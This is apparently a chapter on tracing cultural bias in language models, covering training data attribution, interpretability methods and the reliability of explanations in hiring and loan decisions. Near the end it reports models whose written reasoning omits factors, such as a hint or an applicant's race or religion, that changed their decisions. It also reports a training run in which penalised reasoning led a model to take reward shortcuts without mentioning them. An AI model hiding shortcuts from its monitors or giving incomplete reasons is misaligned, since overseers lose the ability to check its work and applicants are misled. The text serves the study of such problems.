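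Cultural patterns may be more like writing style than like toxic words. Berdoz and colleagues tested their reverse method on a model trained on old books. Its advantage over most rival methods grew as they included more of the top-ranked passages, and they concluded that stylistic influence usually comes from many passages rather than one. This is what we would expect if causation is diffuse, though the evidence is modest because their collection had only two million tokens.

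#### Asking about a concept

A single output is also a poor starting point for tracing a general tendency. If a story puts a Korean student in a kimono at a railway station, an ordinary influence function may return texts about railways. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by replacing the output with a concept. They use a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or flattery, and ask which training examples strengthen it:

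influence on a concept = (gradient of the concept's strength)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on z)

The first term now uses the strength of the concept when the model processes a test question, instead of the loss on a particular text. The last two terms are the same as before, except that this version leaves out the constant 1/n.

To test the method, they fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Selecting examples for removal by concept reduced the malicious behaviour more than selecting them with ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-scoring 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset.

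They also grouped the examples by meaning. When a model gave violent advice about revenge, the ordinary method pointed to groups labelled "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences". The concept method pointed to groups about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which are much more relevant to an investigator.

The simplest approximation, which only measures how strongly each example activates the concept, was 20 times as fast. It sometimes failed completely when the training data had little obvious connection to the trait, as with wrong answers to mathematics problems. But it did best on a real collection of chatbot conversations. A model trained on the 5% of the data that this method ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and scored 0.8 rather than 2.3 for harmful behaviour on a scale of 0 to 100.

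Kowal and colleagues did not test cultural patterns, and their task was easier than tracing a stereotype to pretraining data. They studied fine-tuning on fairly small datasets, and in their main tests half of the examples were known to be bad. The texts behind a stereotype are a tiny part of the pretraining data, and many are harmless on their own.

The choice of concept would also be difficult. A direction for "kimono" would lead mainly to accurate articles about Japan. Tracing the error with Korean characters would require a more specific direction, perhaps one for East Asian dress as a single category, and researchers would first have to show that the model contains it. This would produce only a ranking of documents that strengthen the concept. To measure how much those documents matter, researchers would still need to remove them as a group and retrain the model.

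### Tracing stereotypes to their sources

Li and colleagues traced outputs about food and clothing by counting documents, but few studies change the training data and then measure stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues come closest, using 25 existing models, each with a billion weights and trained on a different mixture of data. Some mixtures left out an entire source, such as the discussion site Reddit, so comparing models trained on them with one trained on the full mixture amounts to leave-group-out retraining.

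Sources are a sensible unit for accountability because developers decide whether to include a source such as Reddit, not whether to include each post on it.

The researchers measured bias with two collections of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In one pair, one sentence says that Italy is known for being full of lazy people, and the other says diligent people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% is neutral. When Reddit was left out of the training data, the scores for gender moved closer to 50% on both tests. The scores for race moved in opposite directions, so whether Reddit appears to make racial stereotypes worse depends on the test.

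Even the result for gender needs caution, because the researchers compared only one model per mixture. Across the ten random seeds, the overall score on CrowS-Pairs varied by about 4 points and the score for physical appearance by 19. In the experiment with sources, removing any source raised the score for physical appearance on that test. It is more likely that the model trained on the full mixture happened to score low than that every source restrains such stereotypes.

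The seed comparison used smaller models, so the variation may differ in models with a billion weights. Mixing two collections also gave uneven results. On StereoSet, a model trained on a mixture with 75% of one collection scored 63.5%, higher than models trained on either collection alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Either the two collections interact or chance explains most of the difference, and training one model per mixture is not enough to tell which.

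A better experiment would train several models with and without each source, using different seeds, and count a result only if it appeared on more than one test. This would be affordable with small models, and a developer could do it before choosing the data for a large one. The result would be an estimate with a margin of error, such as "including this source raises the score by two to five points". It would not identify the individual documents responsible, but the developer could use it to see the effect of its own decision to include a source.

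## What does looking inside the model reveal about culture?

Training data attribution links a model's output to training documents without examining the computations in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies those computations and which of them produce a behaviour. Researchers examine the internal states that a model computes while it processes a particular text, but this doesn't make the weights themselves readable.

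The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers. Each token has its own internal state, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. The state after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. Earlier states may contain information, such as a country, that never reaches the answer.

### Putting internal states into words

Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *CulTrace*, used a second language model, the decoder, to translate internal states into English. They built on an existing method, LatentQA, in which a decoder learns from examples that pair an internal state with a question about it and the correct answer. In an earlier test, such a decoder had to name the persona that hidden instructions had given another model, and it was right more than 80% of the time. To follow a question through a whole model, Yu and colleagues trained a separate version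 of the decoder for every layer of three models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Ministral). A trace then takes three steps:

1. The model under study receives a question, followed by an instruction to answer in a single term and give its reasoning.
2. The researchers copy the internal states for the instruction at each layer. They leave out the states for the question, because the decoder might otherwise simply read the question and answer it. The instruction's states still contain information about the question, since a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones.
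3. They insert the copied states into the decoder and ask it, "What is the assistant thinking about?"

One of the questions was "What are the most commonly eaten snacks at shopping malls in South Korea?" Llama answered hotteok, a filled Korean pancake. For every second layer, the decoder produced a sentence beginning "The assistant is contemplating", a stock phrase that is no evidence of thought. The sentences covered these subjects:

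| Layer | Subject of the decoder's sentence |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | infinity, the nature of time |
| 6–8 | a cultural phenomenon, then the appeal of a snack |
| 10–14 | popular snacks in Japan |
| 16 | students eating snacks during exams |
| 18–20 | Korean snacks, including fried chicken |
| 22 | hotteok |
| 24–28 | Korean convenience stores, snacks in Korean society |
| 30 | the user's taste in food |

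The question names South Korea and never mentions Japan, yet for three of the sampled layers the decoder wrote about Japan.

Yu and colleagues repeated this for 4,020 questions about everyday life in ten countries, and recorded the first layer at which the decoder mentioned the right culture. In a separate run, they asked the decoder directly which culture the state was about and counted how often it was right, averaged over all layers. Seven of the ten countries show the range:

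| Country | First layer with the right culture (Llama) | Right culture named (Llama) | Right culture named (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 50.6% | 62.2% |
| United States | 13.2 | 37.7% | 23.5% |
| Spain | 13.9 | 53.1% | 46.1% |
| South Korea | 15.5 | 49.8% | 42.9% |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 44.4% | 34.4% |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 21.8% | 12.1% |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 6.9% | 3.2% |

Countries that probably appear less often in training text tended to emerge in later layers, and Algeria emerged last in all three models. Yu and colleagues suggest that developers could focus their corrections on the middle layers, where the right culture usually emerges.

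The Japanese snacks in the Korean trace may have little to do with Korea. Japan was the decoder's most common wrong answer for all ten countries, including Ethiopia and Spain, so the snacks don't establish that Llama reaches Korea by way of a neighbouring country. Yu and colleagues treat Japan as Llama's default culture and the United States as Gemma's, and they cite other work in which models favoured these countries when the prompt named no country.

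The other two models give some reason to doubt this. Ministral's most common wrong answer was the Inuit for nine of the ten countries, and the Maasai were among Gemma's five most common wrong answers for every country. It would be odd if a general-purpose model from a French company fell back on Inuit culture when asked about Spain, or if the Maasai had a hidden role in Gemma's answers about Greece.

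More likely, the decoder names a stock example of "a culture" when the state contains only the general idea of one. Counting how often it names each culture for questions unrelated to any country would help settle this.

Yu and colleagues' check does not rule this out. They asked the decoder "What is the answer and why?" and compared its text with the reasoning that the model under study later wrote. From layer 6 onwards, the two texts were more alike than when the decoder received states from science questions or random numbers. This shows that the states contain information about the question before the model has written anything. But the model's stated reasoning is also output, and may not describe how the model reached its answer. The decoder could also have picked up only the topic, since two texts about Korean snacks will resemble each other more than either resembles a physics text.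 States from a question about snacks in another country would have been a harder comparison.

### Representation, cause and origin

Suppose a model puts a Korean student in a kimono, and a decoder detects a representation of Japan in the model's middle layers. Someone who says the model confused Korea with Japan because its training text contains so much about Japan is making three claims, and each needs different evidence.

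A decoder can support the claim that the model's internal states contain information about Japan, within the limits just described. To show that this information caused the model to write "kimono", researchers have to change the states and see whether the output changes too, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use. Testing whether particular training texts put the information there requires changing the training data. CulTrace provides evidence only about what the internal states contain.

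### Switching off neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, went a step further by switching parts of a model off. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that computes a single number, and it counts as active when the number is above zero. The researchers ran text from six cultures (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) through four models and measured how often each neuron was active for each culture. They converted these rates into shares that add up to 1, then calculated:

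entropy = −sum over cultures of (share × log share)

A neuron that is equally active for all six cultures has an entropy of log 6, or about 1.79. A neuron that is active on 30% of the tokens in Danish text and 2% in each of the others has shares of 0.75 for Danish and 0.05 for each of the other five, so its entropy is about 0.96. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as culture neurons.

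Many of these culture neurons might respond only to Danish or Persian as languages. Namazifard and Galke therefore used the same method with Wikipedia articles to find language neurons, and removed those from the culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

Setting a culture's neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting text from that culture and hardly affected their predictions for other cultures. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1, the neurons that remained after the subtraction accounted for about 76% of the decline.

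This is evidence about cause, but the effect is on predicting text in general, and nobody checked whether the models described people's clothing or food differently afterwards. Some of the "culture" neurons left after the subtraction may respond to informal or literary writing, because the cultural text included proverbs, idioms, slang and poetry, whereas the language text was all encyclopaedia articles. The finding that no neuron served all six cultures is not very informative, because the method selects neurons for being active in only a few.

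### Steering towards a culture

Researchers can also add something to the internal state instead of switching something off. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the local knowledge but didn't use it unless the prompt named the country.

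They measured this gap with two-option questions, such as which of two names is more common "here". They asked the questions either in English with a sentence like "I live in Turkey", or in the local language with no country named. Naming the country raised the share of locally correct answers by 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and by 22 points for the version with 27 billion. But when the models wrote short stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and more stereotypical.

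Steering tries to get the local knowledge without the stereotypes. The researchers average the internal states at one layer over many prompts that supply the cultural context, do the same for matching prompts without it, and subtract:

direction = average state with context − average state without context
new state = old state + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push. Steered stories were as varied as those from prompts that named no country, and less stereotypical than those from prompts that named one. A direction computed from questions about names also worked for questions about cities, which suggests it captures something broader than a list of names.

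Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. The result still matters for accountability. If slight steering produces the right answer, a developer who blamed the wrong answer on a lack of local training text can be shown to be mistaken.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, by storing the concepts as overlapping directions in the internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to pull these apart. It learns to rebuild the internal state from a much longer list of features:

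internal state ≈ sum of (strength of feature × direction of feature)

"Sparse" means training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given token. The few active features are often easier to name than neurons, because each tends to respond to one kind of content. People or other language models label a feature from the texts that activate it.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders to look for cultural features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through the models and kept the features whose strength best indicated which country a statement described. A country's profile is the average strength of each of these features for that country. Some features belonged to a single country, while others were shared. East Asian countries, for example, shared features for Asian ethnicity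 and for places in China. A shared feature like this could help explain why a model attributes one country's customs, such as wearing kimonos, to another, though nobody has tested the kimono example.

When creative writing prompts named no country, 33.1% of the responses were closest to the American profile and 26.9% to the British one. These figures depend on the list of countries, which has seven entries for mainly English-speaking places (England, Scotland and the United Kingdom are counted separately) and only one for Africa (Egypt).

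Khanuja and colleagues also turned the profiles into steering directions. In Gemma 2, they compared the steered text with text from a prompt containing "I am from" and the country's name. Two language models, asked which was more faithful to the culture, chose the steered text in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%. Steering also brought out rarer customs (53% against 17%).

Other work is less favourable to steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders steer better than earlier tests had suggested, but still not quite as well as prompts on a general benchmark. This less favourable result may be due to the benchmark's prompts, which another language model tailors to each topic. Such prompts are much stronger than one short sentence about where the user is from.

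### Can a bias be cut out?

If a bias depended on a few internal parts that did nothing else, a developer could remove them without affecting the model's other behaviour. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for such parts behind "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue a text more favourably after "we" than after "they". They wrote 660 prompts covering 165 identities, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and scored four models by subtracting the probability each model gave to unhappy words from the probability it gave to happy ones.

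These parts were the connections between a model's components, and each of the two Llama models has about 540,000 of them. To rank the connections, the researchers ran each prompt again with the identity replaced by "abc". They then estimated how much the score would change if a single connection carried its value from the "abc" run. The estimated effects were concentrated in a small share of the connections. In Llama 3, the top 5% accounted for at least 90% of the total.

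Actually replacing the values had a smaller effect. With the top 5% of connections in Llama 3, the measured bias fell by only 35%. The results for the top 1%, and for equally many random connections, were:

| Model | Fall in bias, top 1% | Fall in bias, random 1% | Fall in common-sense score, top 1% | Fall in common-sense score, random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
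| GPT-2 Large | 15% | 6% | 24% | 29% |
| Llama 2 | 26% | 6% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 36% | 10% | 54% | 50% |

The top connections clearly affect the bias more than random ones do. Replacing the top connections also made the models much worse at choosing sensible continuations, but replacing random connections did about as much damage. This undermines Prama and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is entangled with general language ability. The experiment mainly shows that interfering with 1% of a model's connections badly damages its language ability, whichever ones they are.

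The instability of these connections is more troubling for anyone who hopes to certify a model by examining its internals. After further training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts, only 2% of Llama 2's 300 most important connections for favouring "us" were still among the top 300, compared with 92% in GPT-2 Small. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) had earlier found similar shifts for nationality bias, using prompts such as "Afghan people are so". An internal explanation of one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

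Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, had more success with a finer tool. They switched off individual autoencoder features in Gemma 2 and asked whether it could lose a stereotype and keep related knowledge. The knowledge was matching names to a gender or race. The stereotype was matching professions to one, where they took an even split as the standard:

bias = sum over groups of share × log (share / even share)

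The bias for nurses is zero if the model labels half of them female, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it labels all of them female.

Switching off the features that most affected the model's gender labels for names reduced gender bias for professions by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. Doing the same for race reduced bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. So bias and knowledge are at least partly separable, although most of the bias remained in both cases. Many of the features responded to formal or technical wording rather than demographic terms, so a search for a "race feature" would have missed them.

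The results depended heavily on how the features were chosen. Shan and Mueller selected some features by their effect on the model's output and others by co-occurrence, meaning they tended to be active alongside a group. For race, switching off features that met both criteria could raise the bias by over 95%. For the education level the model assigned to each profession, switching off features chosen by effect raised the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to give almost everyone a bachelor's degree. Switching off features chosen by co-occurrence lowered it by 30.7%. Even the successful edit for race reduced the bias for engineers but increased it for janitors. A developer relying on such an edit would need to test every use it cares about, because the average can improve while a group of people is left worse off.

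### From internal parts back to training data

None of these studies shows which training texts produced a model's features or neurons. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tried to make that link by applying influence functions to one internal part of a model instead of to its output.

The calculation resembles the one Kowal and colleagues used for concepts, but it covers only the part's weights and replaces the strength of a concept with a score for how well the part performs its function.

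Chen and colleagues mainly studied the induction head, a part that helps a model continue repeated sequences. If "Kim Min-ji" appears early in a text and "Kim" appears again later, an induction head makes "Min-ji" more probable. In four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, they ranked the training examples from the period when these heads form by their influence on the heads. When they retrained the models, removing the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total) made the heads form later or more weakly, and adding extra copies made them form sooner. Removing or copying random examples made little difference. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as web code, mathematical markup and strings of gibberish.

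Retraining provides real evidence of the heads' origin. But the examples mostly affected when the heads formed. Models trained with and without them ended up with similar scores, and the heads still developed when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples in the period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads are a collective property of the training data. They did not study culture, but stereotypes are hard to trace to a single document for the same reason. For OLMo 2, which has up to 7 billion weights, they inspected only the top-ranked texts because retraining would have cost too much.

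Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) came closer to social bias in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a study of when a small Llama 3.2 model refuses harmful requests. They fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from the strengths of 75 autoencoder features. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they calculated how one training step on it would change the formula. One feature responded to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and another to text that stereotypes protected groups as inferior. Both made the formula predict that the model would comply.

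The approach had some practical value, since leaving out examples that mainly affected the wrong features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on every example. But the formula approximates the model poorly. On harmful requests, it correctly predicted refusal or compliance 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. An example's effect on the formula may therefore differ substantially from its effect on the model. The method also covers only fine-tuning examples, which a developer can inspect one by one, and not the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

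Suppose a model dresses Korean characters in kimonos, and researchers suspect that a feature for East Asian dress is the cause. Retraining the model without the texts that strengthen this feature would test only where the feature came from. To test whether it causes the error, researchers would also have to switch it off and check that Korean characters stop wearing kimonos while Japanese characters still can. No published study seems to have run both tests for a cultural pattern.

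## Can the explanation of a single decision be trusted?

Suppose an employer uses an AI model to screen job applications and rejects one for "limited relevant experience". The applicant suspects that their foreign surname played a part. Tracing a pattern to training documents or to a feature inside the model would help little, because those methods deal with general tendencies and the applicant is asking about one decision. Even if the law entitles the applicant to a reason, the reason given may not be true.

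An employer can produce such a reason by using software to score how much each part of the application contributed to the result, or by having the model write out its own reasoning. Either way, the applicant needs to know whether more experience would have changed the decision, and whether anything the explanation leaves out also affected it.

### Scoring the parts of an application

Feature attribution methods give each input a score, and the best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation. SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, usually the people in the training data. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

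Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 using only their experience and postcode. To score an applicant with one fact missing, SHAP fills the gap with other people's values and averages the results:

| What the model has about this applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Experience only | 50 |
| Postcode only | 55 |
| Both | 30 |

If experience comes first, it lowers the score by 10 (from 60 to 50), and the postcode then lowers it by 20. If the postcode comes first, it lowers the score by 5, and experience then lowers it by 25. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

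experience = (−10 − 25) / 2 = −17.5
postcode = (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5

The two values add up to −30, the gap between this applicant's score and the average. The employer could truthfully report that experience counted most. But the same application with other people's postcodes would have scored 50 on average, so with a pass mark of 45, the postcode may well have decided the outcome.

### Culture without a cultural feature

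Neither feature in this example is explicitly about culture, but a postcode carries information about ethnicity in a city where ethnic groups live in different districts. A feature that stands in for another is called a proxy. Surnames are obvious proxies, and dialect can be one too, as Hofmann and colleagues showed with paired texts.

Removing names from résumés does not remove the proxies for ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 nameless variants for Singapore, covering four ethnicities and two genders. The variants differed only in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models tested could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, while hobbies and activities gave clues to gender. The models generally favoured details that suggested Chinese or White men.

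One line on a résumé can be enough to change a model's preference. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models preferred the candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college may also signal prestige or region, but an edit that targeted race inside the models greatly reduced the preference, so race was probably a large part of the reason for it.

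A list of scores for such an application might contain "alumni network" and "languages", and the reader would have to work out what they have in common. Shapley values can also understate the effect of a foreign background. Suppose a model deducts 30 points if an application contains any sign of a foreign background, and this one contains three: a surname, a language and a cultural club. Whichever sign is added first accounts for the whole deduction, and the other two add nothing. Each sign comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of −10. If limited experience has a value of −12, it tops the list, although the model deducted two and a half times as many points for the foreign background.

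Changing only the surname would not expose this model either, because the other two signs would still trigger the full deduction. The signs have to be scored, or changed, as a group. Similarly, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can work. But someone still has to recognise that a surname, a language and a club form a group.

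### What a score does not imply

When SHAP or a similar method gives an applicant's experience a negative score, the applicant cannot safely conclude that more experience would help, although that is the natural reading. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this.

The difficulty is clearest in a model with a single feature, where the SHAP score is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose a model adds 10 points for each year of experience up to eight, then subtracts 5 for each further year because it treats such applicants as overqualified, and the average score is 50.

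| Years of experience | Model's score | SHAP score | Effect of one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0 | +10 |
| 10 | 70 | +20 | −5 |

The first applicant has a SHAP score of zero for experience even though experience matters a great deal, and the second has a positive score even though more experience would lower their rating. The scores also depend on how the model rates other people. If it gave beginners higher ratings and the average rose to 70, the second applicant's SHAP score would fall from +20 to 0, although ratings for people with about ten years of experience had stayed the same.

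Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output. Linear roughly means that if the features don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem covers SHAP but not LIME.

Now suppose someone uses only the SHAP score to decide between two hypotheses, such as "more experience helps" and "more experience hurts". The rule has a sensitivity (how reliably it detects the second when it is true) and a specificity (how reliably it accepts the first when *that* is true). Measured on the models where the rule does worst, they obey:

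sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen score, by adjusting how the model treats people far from the applicant until it produces that score. So two models can give this applicant the same score and respond in opposite ways to an extra year of experience.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that every SHAP score is misleading. It applies to models flexible enough to make such adjustments, which includes neural networks but not simple weighted sums. It also requires a feature with more than a few possible values, so it does not directly cover a yes-or-no fact such as whether the applicant has a certificate. To check trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could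 identify if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing on both questions. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but did no better than guessing on images.

People rely on such scores in serious settings. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A company acting in bad faith can also make explanations of this kind look fair when the model is not.

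Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much less elegant alternative, which is to define the question exactly and then run the model many times on altered inputs to see how the output changes. For the rejected applicant, this means submitting the same application with a different surname, then with the surname, language and club all changed. Researchers use the same paired test to detect bias in general, but here it is applied to one person. It answers the applicant's question directly, but someone needs access to the model and has to think of the right change to make.

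### Reasons that the model writes itself

Language models can also give reasons in words. Many write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Most applicants would find this easier to follow than a list of scores, but it isn't guaranteed to include everything that affected the decision.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added text to prompts that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers changed, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Later work found the same in models trained to reason at length. Some of these models wrote that the question contained no hint, although the hint had affected their answers.

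Karvonen and Marks tested this in hiring. They took information technology résumés, varied the names to signal a Black or White man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were small. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which had treated the groups almost equally before, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

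The gaps reached 12 points across the tests and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but they persisted when that language was deleted.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a consideration. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4, using its built-in reasoning, had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and found no acknowledgment of the signal's influence in the reasoning.

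The stated reasons may have been true but incomplete. A gap in someone's experience could make an application borderline, and the name could then decide the outcome. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That is reasonable if "faithful" means that the stated steps contributed to the answer. But an explanation that is faithful in this sense doesn't help an applicant who wants to know about discrimination, because it can leave out the influence of their name.

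### Tests with more models and more kinds of bias

Karvonen and Marks looked for race and gender because they expected to find them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. The software then creates versions of many applications with and without each factor, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor as an unmentioned bias if two conditions hold:

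1. The factor shifts decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain.
2. Among the applications where the decision changed, the model cited the factor as a reason in at most 30%.

They applied this to seven models from 2025 and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. Race and gender again affected decisions, mostly by a few percentage points, and again in favour of women and minorities. They also found factors that few people would have thought to test. QwQ-32B invited candidates with better Spanish to interviews 4 percentage points more often, although the job description listed no language requirement. Three models approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two of those also did so for applicants with a formal tone. Both patterns could easily put immigrants at a disadvantage.

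Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The rejected applicant would have received a specific, checkable and sensible reason, and would have had no way of knowing that the model had approved someone else with the same ratio. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

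Models differ a good deal in what their responses disclose. One factor related to race came up in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes stated that an applicant's background was irrelevant. The study counts that as a mention, which is generous, because calling the background irrelevant is worse than leaving it out if it did affect the decision.

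The search can miss biases because it tests only the factors that a language model generates. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly planted biases in a model, the search found 85% of them. The changes to the applications may also have altered more than the intended factor. Not every unmentioned factor is unfair, so a person still has to judge each one. These limits only slightly weaken the main finding that, at least in these models, an explanation that mentions no bias is poor evidence that the decision was unbiased.

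Comparing many explanations might reveal more than reading one. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same but varying the signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary and wrote a short recommendation for each version. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3%. The recommendations described the women as warmer and the men as more assertive, which looks like a sign of bias.

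But the researchers had also written different adjectives into the résumés, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men, and the recommendations mostly reflected those adjectives. In a smaller test with identical adjectives, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave a higher salary when the résumé had a male name, title and pronouns, while the tone of the recommendations rarely changed significantly. Comparing only the recommendations would probably have missed the gap in pay. The models wrote the recommendations in response to a separate request, not to explain the salary figure. An employer who asks a model to justify a decision afterwards would have much the same problem.

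In the Singapore study, Tan and colleagues found that asking for an explanation could even increase the bias. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, however, reasoning sometimes removed the bias. An employer can't assume either effect without testing its own system.

### Penalising what a model writes

An accident at Google suggests that training away a model's objectionable reasoning is a bad idea. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

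According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

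This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and it did not involve hiring. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen with bias. If a developer penalised every mention of an applicant's ethnicity, the mentions might disappear while ethnicity continued to affect decisions. Grok's frank remarks about applicants' backgrounds are uncomfortable to read, but an auditor can at least investigate them.

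### Removing the influence

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop race and gender from affecting the decision in the first place. Their remedy is a relative of steering. From a set of invented decisions about people, they computed one direction for race and another for gender. At every layer and for every token, they then moved the internal state to the midpoint between the groups:

new state = old state − (position along direction − midpoint) × direction

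If White candidates average 6 along the direction for race and Black candidates average 2, the midpoint is 4. Candidates at 6 and at 2 both move to 4, so this direction no longer distinguishes them.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5, in the four open models where researchers tried it. It also worked on the résumés that included colleges, although its directions came from a different kind of text. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma 3, and the drops for the other two models were in between.

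This is a better result than most attempts to remove a bias from a model have achieved, perhaps because the edit neutralises one signal in one type of decision and leaves stereotypes in general alone. It also makes the written reasons more trustworthy, since an explanation can leave out a factor that no longer affects the decision without misleading anyone. But the edit covers only the directions that somebody has thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks treated race as Black or White and gender as male or female, and an edit for those would not necessarily stop a model from rewarding good Spanish or a formal tone. The edit also requires access to the model's internal states, which an employer renting a commercial model usually lacks.

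### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that decisions with serious consequences call for models people can understand directly. One reason is that a separate explanation always simplifies the model, because an explanation that agreed with the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary.

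For hiring, an interpretable model could be a points system:

points = 5 × years of relevant experience + 20 for the required certificate

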